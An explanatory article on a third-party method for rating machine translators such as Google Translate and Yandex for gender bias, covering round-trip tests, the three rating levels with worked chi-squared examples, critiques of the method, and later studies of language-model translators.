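# Biplav Srivastava's work on rating machine translators for gender bias

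## Why translators change people's gender, and why outsiders would rate them

Machine translation services such as Google Translate sometimes change the gender of the people mentioned in a text. From 2018 to 2021, the computer scientist Biplav Srivastava, with Francesca Rossi, Mariana Bernagozzi and Sheema Usmani, worked out how someone outside the company that makes a translator could test it for this fault, rate it and show users the rating.

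Srivastava and Rossi give the example "He is a Nurse. She is a Optician." (It says "a Optician" because a program inserts job titles into a fixed pattern.) In November 2017 they had Google Translate and Yandex Translate, a Russian service, each translate this text into Turkish, Hindi and Italian and back into English. This is called a round-trip translation, and the language in between is called the middle language. A faithful round trip returns a male nurse and a female optician. When Srivastava and Rossi ran batches with an even mix of genders, Google's translator returned an uneven mix through Turkish and Italian but kept the balance through Hindi. Yandex's translator did the opposite, losing the balance only through Hindi.

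### Where the pronoun goes

Grammar is part of the cause. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts languages into three groups. Finnish and Turkish are genderless languages, which hardly mark a person's gender apart from a few word pairs such as "sister" and "brother". English and Danish are notional gender languages, which mark gender mainly through pronouns. Spanish and Arabic are grammatical gender languages, where every noun has a gender and the articles, adjectives and verbs around it change to agree.

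Turkish has one third-person pronoun, "o", for everybody. "He is a good friend" and "She is a good friend" both become "O iyi bir arkadaş", which is a correct translation of either. When the service translates that sentence back into English, it has to choose a pronoun, and its choice cannot depend on the original one because the Turkish doesn't indicate gender. Hindi also uses a single word for "he" and "she".

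Italian should preserve gender better than Turkish, because it marks gender on verbs, determiners and adjectives as well as nouns, as Mohammadi et al. (2025) describe in *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian*. Srivastava and Rossi attribute the failures in Italian to the fact that its sentences need no subject. "Is a nurse" is correct in Italian, and a service that produces such a sentence has no pronoun to translate back. This can only partly explain the failures, because the article and the noun often still show the gender, though not always. Mohammadi et al. point out that Italian grammar prescribes a masculine form meant to include everyone, and that until recently the higher professions had no feminine words. If a translator drops "she" and then uses a masculine job title, the Italian sentence no longer shows that the person is a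 woman. Srivastava and Rossi did find batches that lost gender in the translation into Italian, and they held that this should not have happened, since Italian can express it. In Turkish the loss is built into the language, so what matters is how the service chooses a gender when it translates back.

Human translators also have to choose a gender when the source text doesn't give one. Savoldi and colleagues cite the cook in Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, whose gender the English text never states. Among translators into five languages with grammatical gender, some made the cook a man and others a woman. *Generating Gender Alternatives* (2024), a paper by Apple researchers, describes how machine translators often turn an ambiguous word into whichever gendered form is most common in their training data, the text they learn from. For example, "the nurse" becomes "enfermera", the Spanish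 word for a female nurse.

Google gave much the same account of its own product in a December 2018 statement, quoted in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018). Google Translate had learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web and offered one translation per query. As a result, its translations leaned masculine for "doctor" and "strong", and feminine for "nurse" and "beautiful".

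Women are underrepresented in the training text. Google Translate was first trained on transcripts from the United Nations and the European Parliament, and women speak only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a standard collection of the parliamentary transcripts. Balancing the number of speakers would not be enough, because the wording is also skewed. Savoldi and colleagues cite a search of one body of text that found 155 doctors explicitly marked as female ("woman doctor", "lady doctor") and 14 marked as male, which suggests that writers assume a doctor is a man unless told otherwise.

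The training text is only part of the cause. Translation models exaggerate the imbalances they learn from it, and their design also matters. According to Savoldi and colleagues, multilingual systems that share one set of components across all languages retain less gender information than systems with separate components for each language, which disadvantages feminine forms. The problem persists in newer technology. *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023) documents it in ChatGPT for Bengali and five other languages with little training text.

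### Why a buyer needs someone else's test

The maker of a translator can search its training text for such imbalances, but a customer gets only an application programming interface (API), through which the customer's software sends text and receives a translation. Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in Automatically Rating the Trustworthiness of Text Processing Services*, call this the black box setting. The customer sees neither the code nor the training data, and has to trust that the developer built the system as the documentation states. Customers can gather their own evidence only through black-box tests, in which they send chosen inputs to the system and study the outputs.

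Srivastava and Rossi illustrate the buyer's position with a startup that builds a posting tool on top of someone else's translator. If the translator refers to a woman as a man, the mistake appears in the startup's product, and the startup can't retrain the translator. It may not even notice the mistake, since machine translations read so fluently that users can miss the errors in them, as Savoldi and colleagues observe. Users who do notice have to spend time fixing them, as when a woman translates her own biography and has to correct the masculine references.

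The startup may also have customers who build on its tool, and each company in this chain takes on the risks of the services beneath it. Srivastava and colleagues note that the large cloud vendors usually offer only one service for each task, so a dissatisfied customer must either change platforms or keep using the service.

Srivastava and Rossi proposed a rating agency independent of both the translator's maker and its buyer. The agency would keep its own test texts, some with an even mix of genders and some deliberately skewed. It would run them through a service and assign one of three ratings. The worst would go to a translator that skews balanced text, and the best to one that returns balanced text even when the original is skewed. API catalogues could list the rating with the service's other details, where a startup would see it before choosing.

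Srivastava and colleagues modeled their ratings on the nutrition label, citing a finding that 76% of American adults read it when they buy packaged food. They note that food manufacturers label their own products, following a regulator's template, whereas third parties would rate AI systems. A black-box test suits third parties because anyone who can buy access to the translator can run it without the maker's help. But the tester can't tell from the outputs alone whether a skewed result comes from the training text or the design of the model. This limitation matters less to a startup choosing between two translators than to an engineer trying to repair one.

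In their studies, the researchers acted as the rating agency themselves. Srivastava was at IBM when the work began. ISSIP's *Biplav Srivastava*, a profile from a professional society, lists him as Distinguished Data Scientist and Master Inventor in the company's Chief Analytics Office. Rossi had been a professor of computer science at the University of Padua before becoming the company's AI Ethics Global Leader, the title given in IBM's *Francesca Rossi*. Bernagozzi and Usmani also worked at IBM. By 2021 Srivastava had moved to the AI Institute at the University of South Carolina. Most of the group therefore worked for a company that sold its own AI services, which made them somewhat less independent than they wanted an agency to be, although the two translators in their first experiment belonged to other companies.

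Srivastava and Rossi presented the rating test in February 2018, at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New Orleans. They described it at greater length in *Rating AI systems for bias to promote trustable applications* (2019), in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. (Srivastava's later review dates that article to 2020, but the volume is from 2019.) All four researchers published two works together in 2021. *VEGA* (Bernagozzi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) introduced a virtual environment in which users can compare translators' ratings, and *Gender Bias in Online Language Translators* (Bernagozzi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) surveyed how people perceive the bias and use the ratings. The 2023 review, which Srivastava and Bernagozzi wrote with Kausik Lakkaraju and Marco Valtorta of South Carolina, discusses the translator ratings alongside similar ones for chatbots.

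### The Google Translate study of 2018

Seven months after the New Orleans conference, Prates and colleagues, at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, released a much larger test of Google Translate. They put each of 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into a simple sentence, such as "he or she is an engineer", in 12 languages where such a sentence doesn't specify the person's gender. Then they had Google translate the sentences into English. Because the test translates in only one direction and starts from sentences without gender, Google Translate must have added any "he" or "she" in the English.

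It added "he" far more often than "she". Averaged over jobs and languages, 58.9% of the translated sentences had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one. Prates and colleagues could not identify a pronoun in the rest. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the male share was 71.6% and the female share 4.2%. The shares were closer for healthcare jobs, at 49.6% male and 23.3% female.

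The source language also mattered, with 2.7% of Turkish sentences coming out female compared with 34.4% of Finnish ones. Healthcare jobs in Finnish and Hungarian came out female significantly more often than male. None of these languages has separate words for "he" and "she", so grammar alone cannot explain the difference. This is a good reason to test a translator on each language separately, as Srivastava and Rossi did.

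Many of these jobs are mostly done by men, so Prates and colleagues set a lenient standard, under which a translator may reflect the inequality in society but should not exceed it. Google's translator still failed. Women's share of employment, averaged over the same occupations, was 35.94%, three times the share of female pronouns. This comparison is a little harsh, because the pronoun figure counts every sentence, including those with a neutral pronoun or none. Among sentences with "he" or "she" alone, the female share is about 17%, still less than half the employment figure. The employment figures are also American, while the sentences were in Malay and Yoruba. But another country's figures would probably not change the result for healthcare support, where women held 87.1% of the American jobs and only 25% of the pronouns were female.

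In December 2018, three months after the study appeared, Google began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. Google cited no particular research in its statement, and Prates and colleagues say they cannot know whether their paper contributed to the change. They welcomed it as a first step but noted that it covered few languages and did not provide for non-binary people. Their figures, like Srivastava and Rossi's from November 2017, therefore describe an earlier version of the product.

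Prates and colleagues studied which gender a translator supplies when the source gives none, and compared the results with the labour market. Srivastava and Rossi instead studied what happens to a gender that the source does state, judging the output against the input. A rating agency using their approach does not need to find employment figures for every country or decide how much inequality a translator may fairly reproduce.

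The two standards can also lead to opposite conclusions. If a translator used female pronouns for each occupation in exact proportion to the share of women working in it, Prates and colleagues would not object. But if a large batch of sentences about equal numbers of men and women, spread over the same jobs, were translated into Turkish and back, the result would have nearly two men for every woman, and Srivastava and Rossi would call the translator biased. Their method is less precise about where the fault arises, because a round trip involves two translations and either can lose the gender, while Prates and colleagues look at only one.

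## Running the test and assigning a rating

### The test texts

Before testing a translator, the rating agency must declare which mix of genders counts as balanced and which mixes count as skewed. In *Towards Composable Bias Rating of AI Services*, Srivastava and Rossi (2018) write a mix as the shares of He, She and Other, which add up to 1. They declared (0.5, 0.5, 0) to be balanced, and (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) to be skewed. Other is 0 in all three because the test texts contain only "he" and "she". The category is needed for the output, where a translator may write "it" or "that", or omit the pronoun.

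Another agency could declare different numbers. The software accepts any number of balanced and skewed distributions, and Srivastava and Rossi experimented with other choices. *Assigning Bias Ratings to Services* (2019), an IBM patent application for the same method, gives an example in which even a 60/40 split counts as biased. The attribute can also be something other than gender. Srivastava and Rossi suggest place of worship, with the values church, mosque, temple, synagogue and other.

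Each test text has two sentences, so it can include both genders. A program fills in a pronoun and an occupation in each sentence, as in "She is a Florist. He is a Gardener." The occupations come from a public web page for English learners, apparently an earlier version of Grammar.cl's *Professions & Occupations*. The current page lists about 60 jobs, far fewer than Prates and colleagues used. Some of its job titles, such as "fireman" and "postman", already indicate a gender, so a program that used the list unedited could write "She is a Postman."

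Each data block has 20 texts, which together contain 40 pronouns. The balanced block has 20 pronouns of each gender. One skewed block has 36 instances of "he" and 4 of "she", and the other has the reverse. The test then translates each text into another language and back.

### From pronoun counts to a rating

The software counts the pronouns in the English that comes back. When Srivastava and Rossi translated their sentences about a nurse and an optician into Turkish and back, Yandex returned "She's a nurse. An Optician." That counts as one She and one Other, or (0, 0.5, 0.5). With Hindi, both translators returned a female nurse and a male optician, the reverse of the original. The result is still (0.5, 0.5, 0), because the method measures the mix of pronouns in a block and doesn't track which person each pronoun refers to.

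A chi-squared test then measures how far the returned counts are from the declared distributions, allowing for the differences that chance alone would produce. If the result is above a cut-off, the software treats the two as significantly different, and otherwise as similar. Srivastava and Rossi set the cut-off at 95% confidence, so counts that came from the declared distribution would still give a result above it about 5% of the time. Their design allows other measures of difference, but they used only this one in the experiment.

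The rating takes one or two stages. In stage one, the translator receives the balanced block. If its output is skewed, the translator must have introduced the skew, so it gets the worst rating, biased system (BS). If the output isn't skewed, the translator receives the skewed blocks in stage two. A translator whose output is then skewed gets the middle rating, data-sensitive biased system (DSBS), because it passes on whatever imbalance it receives. A translator that returns a balanced mix gets the best rating, unbiased compensating system (UCS).

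The agency runs the balanced block first because doing so can save a second test. A translator that skews balanced text gets BS regardless of how it handles skewed text, so the agency can stop there. Starting with skewed text would always require a second test, because skewed output could mean either BS or DSBS, and balanced output would still leave the agency to check how the translator handles balanced text. Srivastava and Rossi count three tests for this reversed order and two for their own, but they are counting the tests in the whole decision tree. A single translator never needs more than two in either order.

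A translator can earn the best rating only by changing people's gender. To turn a block with 36 men and 4 women into an even mix of "he" and "she", it has to turn 16 of the men into women. Srivastava and Rossi regard this as compensating for a bias in the input. But in an IBM patent, *Generating representative unstructured data to test artificial intelligence services for bias*, Srivastava, Rossi and Mojsilovic (2020) write that turning a text with 90% male pronouns into an evenly split one may itself count as bias. They add that the right distribution depends on the setting. A tester of hiring software, for example, might expect an even split between men and women, but expect each race to appear in proportion to its share of the population. Whether UCS is better than DSBS therefore depends on what the user needs. A company translating a staff list would presumably want the genders left unchanged.

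### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic and do not come from the experiment. Suppose a translator receives the balanced block and returns 30 He and 10 She. When two sets of counts have the same total, the chi-squared statistic is

χ² = Σ (a − b)² / (a + b)

where a and b are the two counts for one category and the sum runs over the categories. Comparing the output with the balanced pattern of 20 He and 20 She gives

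(30 − 20)²/50 + (10 − 20)²/30 = 2.00 + 3.33 = 5.33

and comparing it with the skewed pattern of 36 He and 4 She gives

(30 − 36)²/66 + (10 − 4)²/14 = 0.55 + 2.57 = 3.12.

The cut-off is 3.84, so the output differs significantly from the balanced pattern (5.33) but not from the skewed one (3.12), and the translator gets a BS rating. In their implementation, Srivastava and Rossi compare the stage-one output with the skewed patterns, so the rating depends on the 3.12. *Assigning Bias Ratings to Services* defines a BS translator as one whose output differs significantly from the balanced baseline, so under that definition the rating depends on the 5.33. Both methods give the same rating here.

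The calculation assumes that Other, which is empty in both sets of counts, can be left out. According to SciJava's *ChiSquareTest*, a copy of the documentation for the Apache software library used in the experiment, the two-sample test returns an error if a category is empty on both sides. Leaving out Other gives two categories and one degree of freedom, which is the number of categories minus one. LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values* gives the cut-off for one degree of freedom as 3.841. If the translator had returned even one Other, there would be three categories and the cut-off would rise to 5.991.

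The example also counts all 40 pronouns. Srivastava and Rossi write that they converted shares into counts using the size of the data block, which could instead mean its 20 texts. With 20 counts in the same proportions, both statistics would halve, to 2.67 and 1.56. The output would then be similar to both the balanced and the skewed patterns, though it would still get BS under their implementation.

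Suppose instead that the translator returns 22 He and 18 She from the balanced block. The statistic is 12.29 against the pattern of 36 He and 4 She, and 18.46 against the reverse. The output matches neither skewed pattern, so the translator moves to stage two. If it returns the block of 36 He and 4 She as 35 He and 5 She, the statistic against the balanced pattern is 13.09, and the output counts as skewed. If it returns 24 He and 16 She, the statistic is 0.81, and the output counts as balanced. The same result on the other skewed block would confirm a rating of DSBS in the first case and UCS in the second.

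The two skewed blocks may also give different results. Srivastava and Rossi combine comparisons using a rule they call worst case, which counts the whole set as a match if any one comparison finds a match. This is strict in stage one, since resembling either skewed pattern is enough for BS, but taken literally it is lenient in stage two, because a translator that balanced only one of the skewed blocks would earn UCS.

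### The ratings of Google and Yandex

Srivastava and Rossi chose their two translators partly for practical reasons, such as price, documentation and whether a program could call the service many times in a short period. They used eight middle languages that both services supported. For each pairing of translator and language, they prepared one balanced and two skewed blocks, 60 texts in total, and had each text translated into the middle language and back. This came to 120 translations per pairing and 1,920 in all. They ran all three blocks every time, so the experiment didn't use the shortcut of stopping after stage one.

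| Middle language | Google | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | BS | DSBS |
| Russian | DSBS | DSBS |
| Italian | BS | DSBS |
| Spanish | DSBS | DSBS |
| Hindi | UCS | BS |
| Portuguese | DSBS | DSBS |
| French | DSBS | DSBS |
| Arabic | DSBS | DSBS |
| **Overall** | BS | BS |
| **Overall without Turkish and Hindi** | BS | DSBS |

Twelve of the 16 pairings got the middle rating. A translator's overall rating is the worst one it received in any language, so a single BS gives the whole service a BS. Google had two and Yandex had one, so both were rated BS overall. A startup that publishes only in Spanish and French would learn more from those two rows, where both services got DSBS, than from the overall rating.

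Srivastava and Rossi also calculated the overall rating without Turkish and Hindi, whose pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she". This raises Yandex to DSBS, since its only BS was in Hindi. Google remains at BS because of its Italian result, which they attribute to sentences without a subject. This problem didn't affect every text. Google's Italian version of the nurse and optician example kept both pronouns ("Lui" and "Lei"), and the translation back into English was correct.

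Some of the middle ratings are questionable. Through Arabic, both translators lost both genders in the nurse and optician example, yet both were rated DSBS, which is supposed to mean that a translator preserves the mix of genders it receives. This is possibly because a block full of Other pronouns resembles neither the skewed patterns in stage one nor the balanced pattern in stage two, and a translator that matches none of these patterns gets DSBS by default. Yandex's DSBS rating in Turkish could have the same cause, since half of the pronouns in its sample output were Other.

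The ratings describe the two services as they were in 2017. Srivastava and Rossi called the results preliminary and presented the experiment as a check that the method could work. They thought a definitive rating would require testing every middle language that a translator supports, other kinds of sentences, blocks of different sizes, and more than one way of comparing distributions. They also wanted to look beyond pronouns, because some languages show a person's gender in the verb.

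The published table doesn't show how close each result was to the cut-off, so a translator that narrowly fails looks the same as one that turns every "she" into "he". *Assigning Bias Ratings to Services* includes two possible remedies. The agency could divide each rating into finer levels by the size of the deviation, and it could attach a score for its confidence in the rating.

### Rating two services used in sequence

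Developers often feed the output of one AI service into another. Srivastava and Rossi give the example of an application that judges the mood of a picture. One service writes a caption, and a second decides whether the caption is positive or negative. An agency could test the whole application as if it were a single service, but every new combination would need a new test. Ten captioning services and ten mood detectors, for example, would make 100 possible pairs but only 20 individual services. Srivastava and colleagues argue that ratings can work for large applications only if the agency can calculate the rating of the whole from the ratings of its parts.

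Srivastava and Rossi therefore drew up a table for combining ratings. The rows give the rating of the service that runs first, and the columns give the rating of the one that receives its output.

| Runs first | Followed by BS | Followed by UCS | Followed by DSBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BS** | BS, UCS or DSBS | UCS | BS |
| **UCS** | BS | UCS | DSBS |
| **DSBS** | BS | UCS | DSBS |

The combination usually takes the rating of the last service, because that service produces what the user sees. A UCS service at the end evens out any skew it receives. A BS service at the end adds its own skew if the service before it isn't BS. A DSBS service at the end passes on what it receives, so after a BS service the result is BS. After a UCS service, it receives a balanced mix and leaves it balanced, but it cannot even out a skew itself, and the table rates the pair DSBS.

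The exception is a pair of BS services. They might skew the text in the same direction, or one might cancel out the other's skew. Their ratings don't show the direction of the skew, so the agency has to test the pair as a new service.

An application's rating therefore depends on the order of its services. A captioning service rated BS followed by a translator rated UCS gives a UCS application. If the UCS service runs first and the BS service last, the application is BS because no later service corrects the skew. For a longer chain, a developer can apply the table one step at a time.

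Srivastava and Rossi recommend rating the last service first, because if it is UCS, the whole application is UCS and nobody needs to test the other service. *Assigning Bias Ratings to Services* also points out that a developer can use a service with a known bias, perhaps because it is cheaper or more accurate, as long as a UCS service comes after it. In the 2017 experiment, though, only Google's translator with Hindi was rated UCS, so a developer would have had few such services to choose from.

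The table follows from the definitions of the three ratings. Srivastava and Rossi did not check it by rating two services separately and then testing them together. The table assumes that a UCS service can correct any skew it receives, although the agency has tested the service only on the skewed mixes it declared.

Google's BS rating for Turkish applies to a pair of translators, since a round trip uses two in sequence. Nobody can work backward from the table to find each translator's own rating, because several combinations could produce BS. A startup that only translates posts from English into Turkish would therefore be relying on a rating that also covers a translator it doesn't use.

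Both services in a sequence also need ratings on the same scale. Srivastava, Rossi, Usmani and Bernagozzi rated chatbots in 2020 with a different set of labels, which show whether a chatbot's behavior changes with its model, its training data or the people who talk to it. A developer who connects a translator to a chatbot therefore can't look up the combined rating in the table. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the translator and chatbot ratings are useful for individual systems but do not generalize.

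## How far the rating can be trusted

### Six invented translators

One way to check the rating is to apply it to invented translators that treat pronouns in a simple, fixed way, such as the six in this table. Each receives the three blocks that Srivastava and Rossi used, with 40 pronouns per block, and gets the rating that their rules produce. Srivastava and Rossi did not work through these cases.

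| What the translator does | Balanced block comes back as | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every pronoun | 20 He, 20 She | DSBS |
| Swaps every "he" and "she" | 20 He, 20 She | DSBS |
| Drops every pronoun | 40 Other | DSBS |
| Turns every "she" into "he" | 40 He | DSBS |
| Turns one "she" in three into "he" | 27 He, 13 She | UCS |
| Ignores the original and chooses by job, making half the jobs female | 20 He, 20 She | UCS |

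A translator that keeps every pronoun makes no mistakes, but it can't get the best rating because that requires changing the gender of some people in the text. It gets DSBS instead, which Srivastava and Rossi call a negative rating.

A translator that swaps the pronouns gets every person's gender wrong and still receives the same rating. An agency could easily catch this because its own program generates the test texts, so it can look up which pronoun went with which job.

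Google and Yandex seemed to choose gender by job with Hindi, where both made the nurse a woman and the optician a man. If a service always does this, its mix of pronouns depends on the list of jobs and not on the genders in the original. If it treats half the jobs as male and half as female, its output is balanced in every block and it earns UCS. If it treats most of them as male, it earns BS. Through Hindi, Google got the only UCS in the experiment and Yandex got BS, so both ratings could come from stereotyping. The paper shows its calculation only for Google's Spanish results, so readers can't check the Hindi ones.

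The translator that drops every pronoun avoids the worst rating because none of the declared mixes includes Other. Each Other pronoun therefore adds exactly 1 to the chi-squared statistic, and the cut-off for three categories is 5.99. A block with at least six Others differs from every declared mix, whatever the remaining pronouns are, so a translator that returns that many in every 40-pronoun block always gets DSBS. This may have happened to Google and Yandex with Arabic.

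Turning every "she" into "he" also narrowly avoids the worst rating, BS. Comparing 40 He with the skewed pattern of 36 He and 4 She gives a statistic of 4.21, slightly above the cut-off of 3.84, so the output is too male to match the skewed pattern. If a single "she" survived, the statistic would be 1.92 and the translator would get BS. This assumes that the software leaves out the empty Other category. With three categories, the higher cut-off would give BS in both cases. If the output is compared with the balanced mix instead, as in IBM's patent application, the translator that drops every pronoun and the one that makes everybody male both get BS.

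The translator that turns one woman in three into a man benefits from the lenient "worst case" rule in stage two. Its output from the balanced block, 27 He and 13 She, matches neither skewed pattern, so it moves to stage two. There, it turns the block of 4 men and 36 women into 16 men and 24 women, which is close enough to even to count as balanced. It turns the opposite block into 37 men and 3 women, which doesn't count as balanced, but one match is enough for a UCS rating.

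If the agency required balanced translations of both skewed blocks, this translator would be rated DSBS. Srivastava and Rossi suggest exploring a vote among the comparisons as an alternative when there are many declared mixes.

### The effect of sample size

It is unclear whether the software used 20 or 40 counts per block, and the difference matters a great deal. With 20, even an output of 14 He and 6 She matches both the balanced and the skewed pattern, so the translator gets the rating BS.

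A translator that chose each pronoun by coin toss would favor neither gender. With 20 pronouns counted, it would still be rated BS about 26% of the time, because 13 of one gender are enough to match a skewed pattern. With 40 counted, a match takes 30 of one gender, and the chance of a BS rating falls to about 0.2%.

The cause is how stage one uses the chi-squared test. A high result is evidence that two sets of counts differ. Stage one treats a low result as proof of skew, even though a low result isn't evidence that the counts are the same, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference.

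More text creates the opposite problem. A translator that returns 30 He and 10 She from 40 pronouns gets BS. If it returned 300 He and 100 She from 400, the statistic against the skewed pattern would be 31.2, and the translator would move on to stage two. If it returned the same mix from the skewed blocks, it would get DSBS. With enough text, nearly every translator would get DSBS, because few would match one of the declared mixes almost exactly.

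Larger blocks of text alone would change the ratings without making them more accurate. Reporting the percentage of people whose gender changed in translation, with a margin of error, would avoid this problem, because more text would only narrow the margin.

### The round trip and the combination table

The rating doesn't identify which half of a round trip lost the gender, though a reader can often tell from the text in the middle language. The Turkish version of the nurse and optician example has no gender, so the gender was lost in the translation into Turkish. Google's Arabic version has both "huwa" ("he") and "hiya" ("she"), so the gender was lost in the translation back into English, which reads "It is Nars. They are optics." A startup posting in Arabic would have published the right pronouns but the wrong job titles.

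The round trip can also hide mistakes. Google's French version began "Il est une infirmière", which combines "he" with the feminine form of "a nurse". Yandex's Spanish version mismatched the genders for both people, with "Él es una Enfermera" for the man and "Ella es un Oftalmólogo" for the woman. English articles and most English job titles have no gender, so these mistakes disappeared in the translation back into English, and both services appeared to have preserved the genders perfectly. These examples suggest that the agency should check nouns and articles as well as pronouns and verbs, and should do so in the middle language.

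One entry in the table for combining ratings contradicts the definitions. The table lists a UCS service followed by a DSBS service as DSBS, but this pair always returns balanced output, so it meets the definition of UCS. Srivastava and Rossi reason that the pair behaves like the second service, but here the second service never receives skewed text. The 2023 review by Srivastava and colleagues repeats the entry. The mistake errs on the side of caution because it makes the pair look worse than it is, but it could mislead a developer into thinking that a UCS service helps only when it runs last.

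### The work of correcting a translation

Even a correct rating would not measure how much trouble a biased translator causes its users. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured this by asking 88 people to correct Google's translations from English into Italian, Spanish and German. Most were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students. For samples of 250 sentences, one person corrected each translation to describe a woman and a different person corrected it to describe a man, so familiarity with a sentence could not speed up the second correction.

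Correcting 250 sentences to describe women took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes, compared with 1 hour 8 minutes to describe men. The feminine versions needed 12.7 edits per 100 words and the masculine ones 4.0. People changed 221 of the 250 sentences for the feminine version and 64 for the masculine.

The gap was smallest when the English text stated the person's gender, as the texts in the rating test do, but the feminine versions still took 36% longer. For ambiguous sentences translated into German, the feminine versions took more than four times as long (2 hours 12 minutes against 30 minutes).

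Savoldi and colleagues estimated what a customer would pay for 5,629 words of English translated into Italian. If the price depended on the amount of editing, the feminine version would cost €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30. If the price depended only on the length of the original, both would cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra editing for the feminine version for free.

They then checked whether an automatic measure of bias could predict the extra effort. To compute it, they scored each machine translation against a feminine and a masculine reference translation using BLEU, a standard score for overlapping wording, and took the difference between the two scores. Across sentences, the measure had a correlation of −0.19 with the gap in edits and −0.18 with the gap in time. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1, because a higher BLEU score should mean less editing.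 The gaps in edits and time correlated with each other at 0.54.

The study did not test pronoun counts, but they would miss many of these corrections, such as changing "amigo" to "amiga" in Spanish. The size of the gaps also depends on the material, since every sentence mentioned a person whose gender the translation had to show. Such sentences are rarer in ordinary text, so the difference in total editing time would be smaller.

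### How newer translators handle gender

Three ratings may also be too few to distinguish between services. Google and Yandex both got a DSBS rating in Spanish and French in 2017. *Good, but not always Fair* (Piazzolla, Savoldi and Bentivogli, 2024) analyzed Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT in more detail in Spanish, French and Italian, and found significant differences in how they translated gender, despite their overall quality.

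Later tests include language models, which many people now use as translators. For *GENDEROUS* (2025), Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems wrote 510 English sentences that don't reveal a person's gender, such as "The clever assistant finished the work." In February and March 2025, they had Google Translate, DeepL and two language models, GPT-4o and EuroLLM, translate the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. People then labeled the gender of each translated job title.

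In Greek, German and Spanish, most translations were masculine, averaging 77% for GPT-4o, 71% for Google, 70% for DeepL and 66% for EuroLLM, whose lower figure partly reflects its many errors. Most Dutch translations were neutral, because many Dutch job titles apply to anyone. Adjectives stereotypically associated with women, such as "pleasant" and "shy", made masculine translations less likely for jobs done mostly by women, but jobs done mostly by men, or by both, were translated as masculine almost regardless of the adjective.

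Thirty of the sentences used "their", as in "The assistant finished their work." This did not produce more neutral translations in Greek, German or Spanish. Google and DeepL sometimes treated "their" as a plural and translated one firefighter as several.

GPT-4o did much better when the researchers asked it for every possible gender alternative. In German, for example, 29% of its translations were masculine, 29% feminine and 16% neutral. EuroLLM mostly failed to give usable answers to the same request. A language model's rating could therefore depend on how the agency words its request, which was not a problem with the services of 2017.

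Checking nouns also takes more work than counting pronouns. Hackenbuchner and colleagues had GPT-4o label the translations and compared its labels with their own. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement ranged from 0.85 for DeepL's Greek translations to 0.09 for EuroLLM's Dutch ones. An agency would still need people who know each language.

Two papers in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026) study translation from languages other than English. Xu, Mendes and Hsu tested how Google, DeepL and six language models translated 495 Chinese sentences about people's jobs into Portuguese. When the Chinese sentence didn't specify a gender, 78% to 93% of the translations were masculine, depending on the system. When the word for "male" or "female" came directly before the job title, every system got the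 gender right.

The systems differed most on complex sentences that named the job first and revealed the gender only in a later pronoun. DeepL translated the job correctly in 24.4% of such sentences about women. Its accuracy was 64.5 percentage points higher for men, and Google's gap was 48.9 points. GPT, Claude and Qwen handled men and women about equally well, but the Llama model still favored men. So the best language models are now good at preserving a gender that the source states, but they still tend to default to a man when it states none. Under the 2018 rules, they would be rated only DSBS for preserving the stated gender.

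Albayrak's *WinoTR*, the other workshop paper, tested how much stating a person's gender changes the translation. In 2025, Google, DeepL and GPT-4o translated its 4,752 Turkish sentences into German and Spanish. Some sentences contained the word for "man" or "woman", and others gave no gender. When no gender was given, 62.9% of the translations matched the stereotype for the job. The share was 75.4% when the stated gender fitted the stereotype and 50.7% when it didn't.

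Albayrak concludes that including a gender word has almost no effect, because sentences with one matched the stereotype 63.0% of the time overall. But that average combines two opposite effects of about 12 percentage points each, which cancel out. It is more informative that 50.7% of translations followed the stereotype even when the Turkish indicated the opposite gender. The exact figures are uncertain, because the software could not reliably identify the gender in about 43% of the translations.

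### The move to causal ratings

*WinoTR* uses causal analysis, which estimates how much changing one factor, such as a person's gender, changes the output. Srivastava's group had already applied this approach to programs that score how positive or negative a text is, in *Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens* (Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta, 2023). A later paper from the group, *The Effect of Human v/s Synthetic Test Data and Round-tripping on Assessment* (Lakkaraju, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), calls the earlier translator ratings effective but notes that they gave no causal interpretation.

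The test sentences include pairs such as "I made this boy feel grim" and "I made this girl feel grim." The score should depend on the emotion word, not the gender. The software uses a t-test to compare the scores for each pair of groups, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. It runs the test at three confidence levels, counts the significant differences, and gives more weight to those found at the highest level.

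A second measure deals with test data in which gender and emotion are linked. If most sentences about women contain "grim" and most about men contain "happy", a simple comparison can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the gender. The software therefore calculates the effect of each word separately for each gender and averages the results according to each gender's share of the data:

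P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z)

Here X is the emotion word, Y is the score, Z is the gender, and the sum runs over the genders. The measure of bias is the percentage by which this adjustment changes the expected score. The software then ranks the systems and divides the ranking into levels, usually three.

This approach would catch some of the faults in the translator test. If an agency changed only "he" to "she" in a sentence and checked whether the translation changed to match, it would notice a translator that swaps or drops pronouns. But the new ratings have weaknesses too. A system's level depends on which other systems the agency tests with it, and the first measure counts significant differences without considering their size. To check the method, the group built a system that gives every text about a woman the highest score and all others the lowest. In one test it got a better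 rating than TextBlob, a widely available program, probably because the group's system treats men and people of unstated gender alike and so produces fewer significant differences, however large they are.

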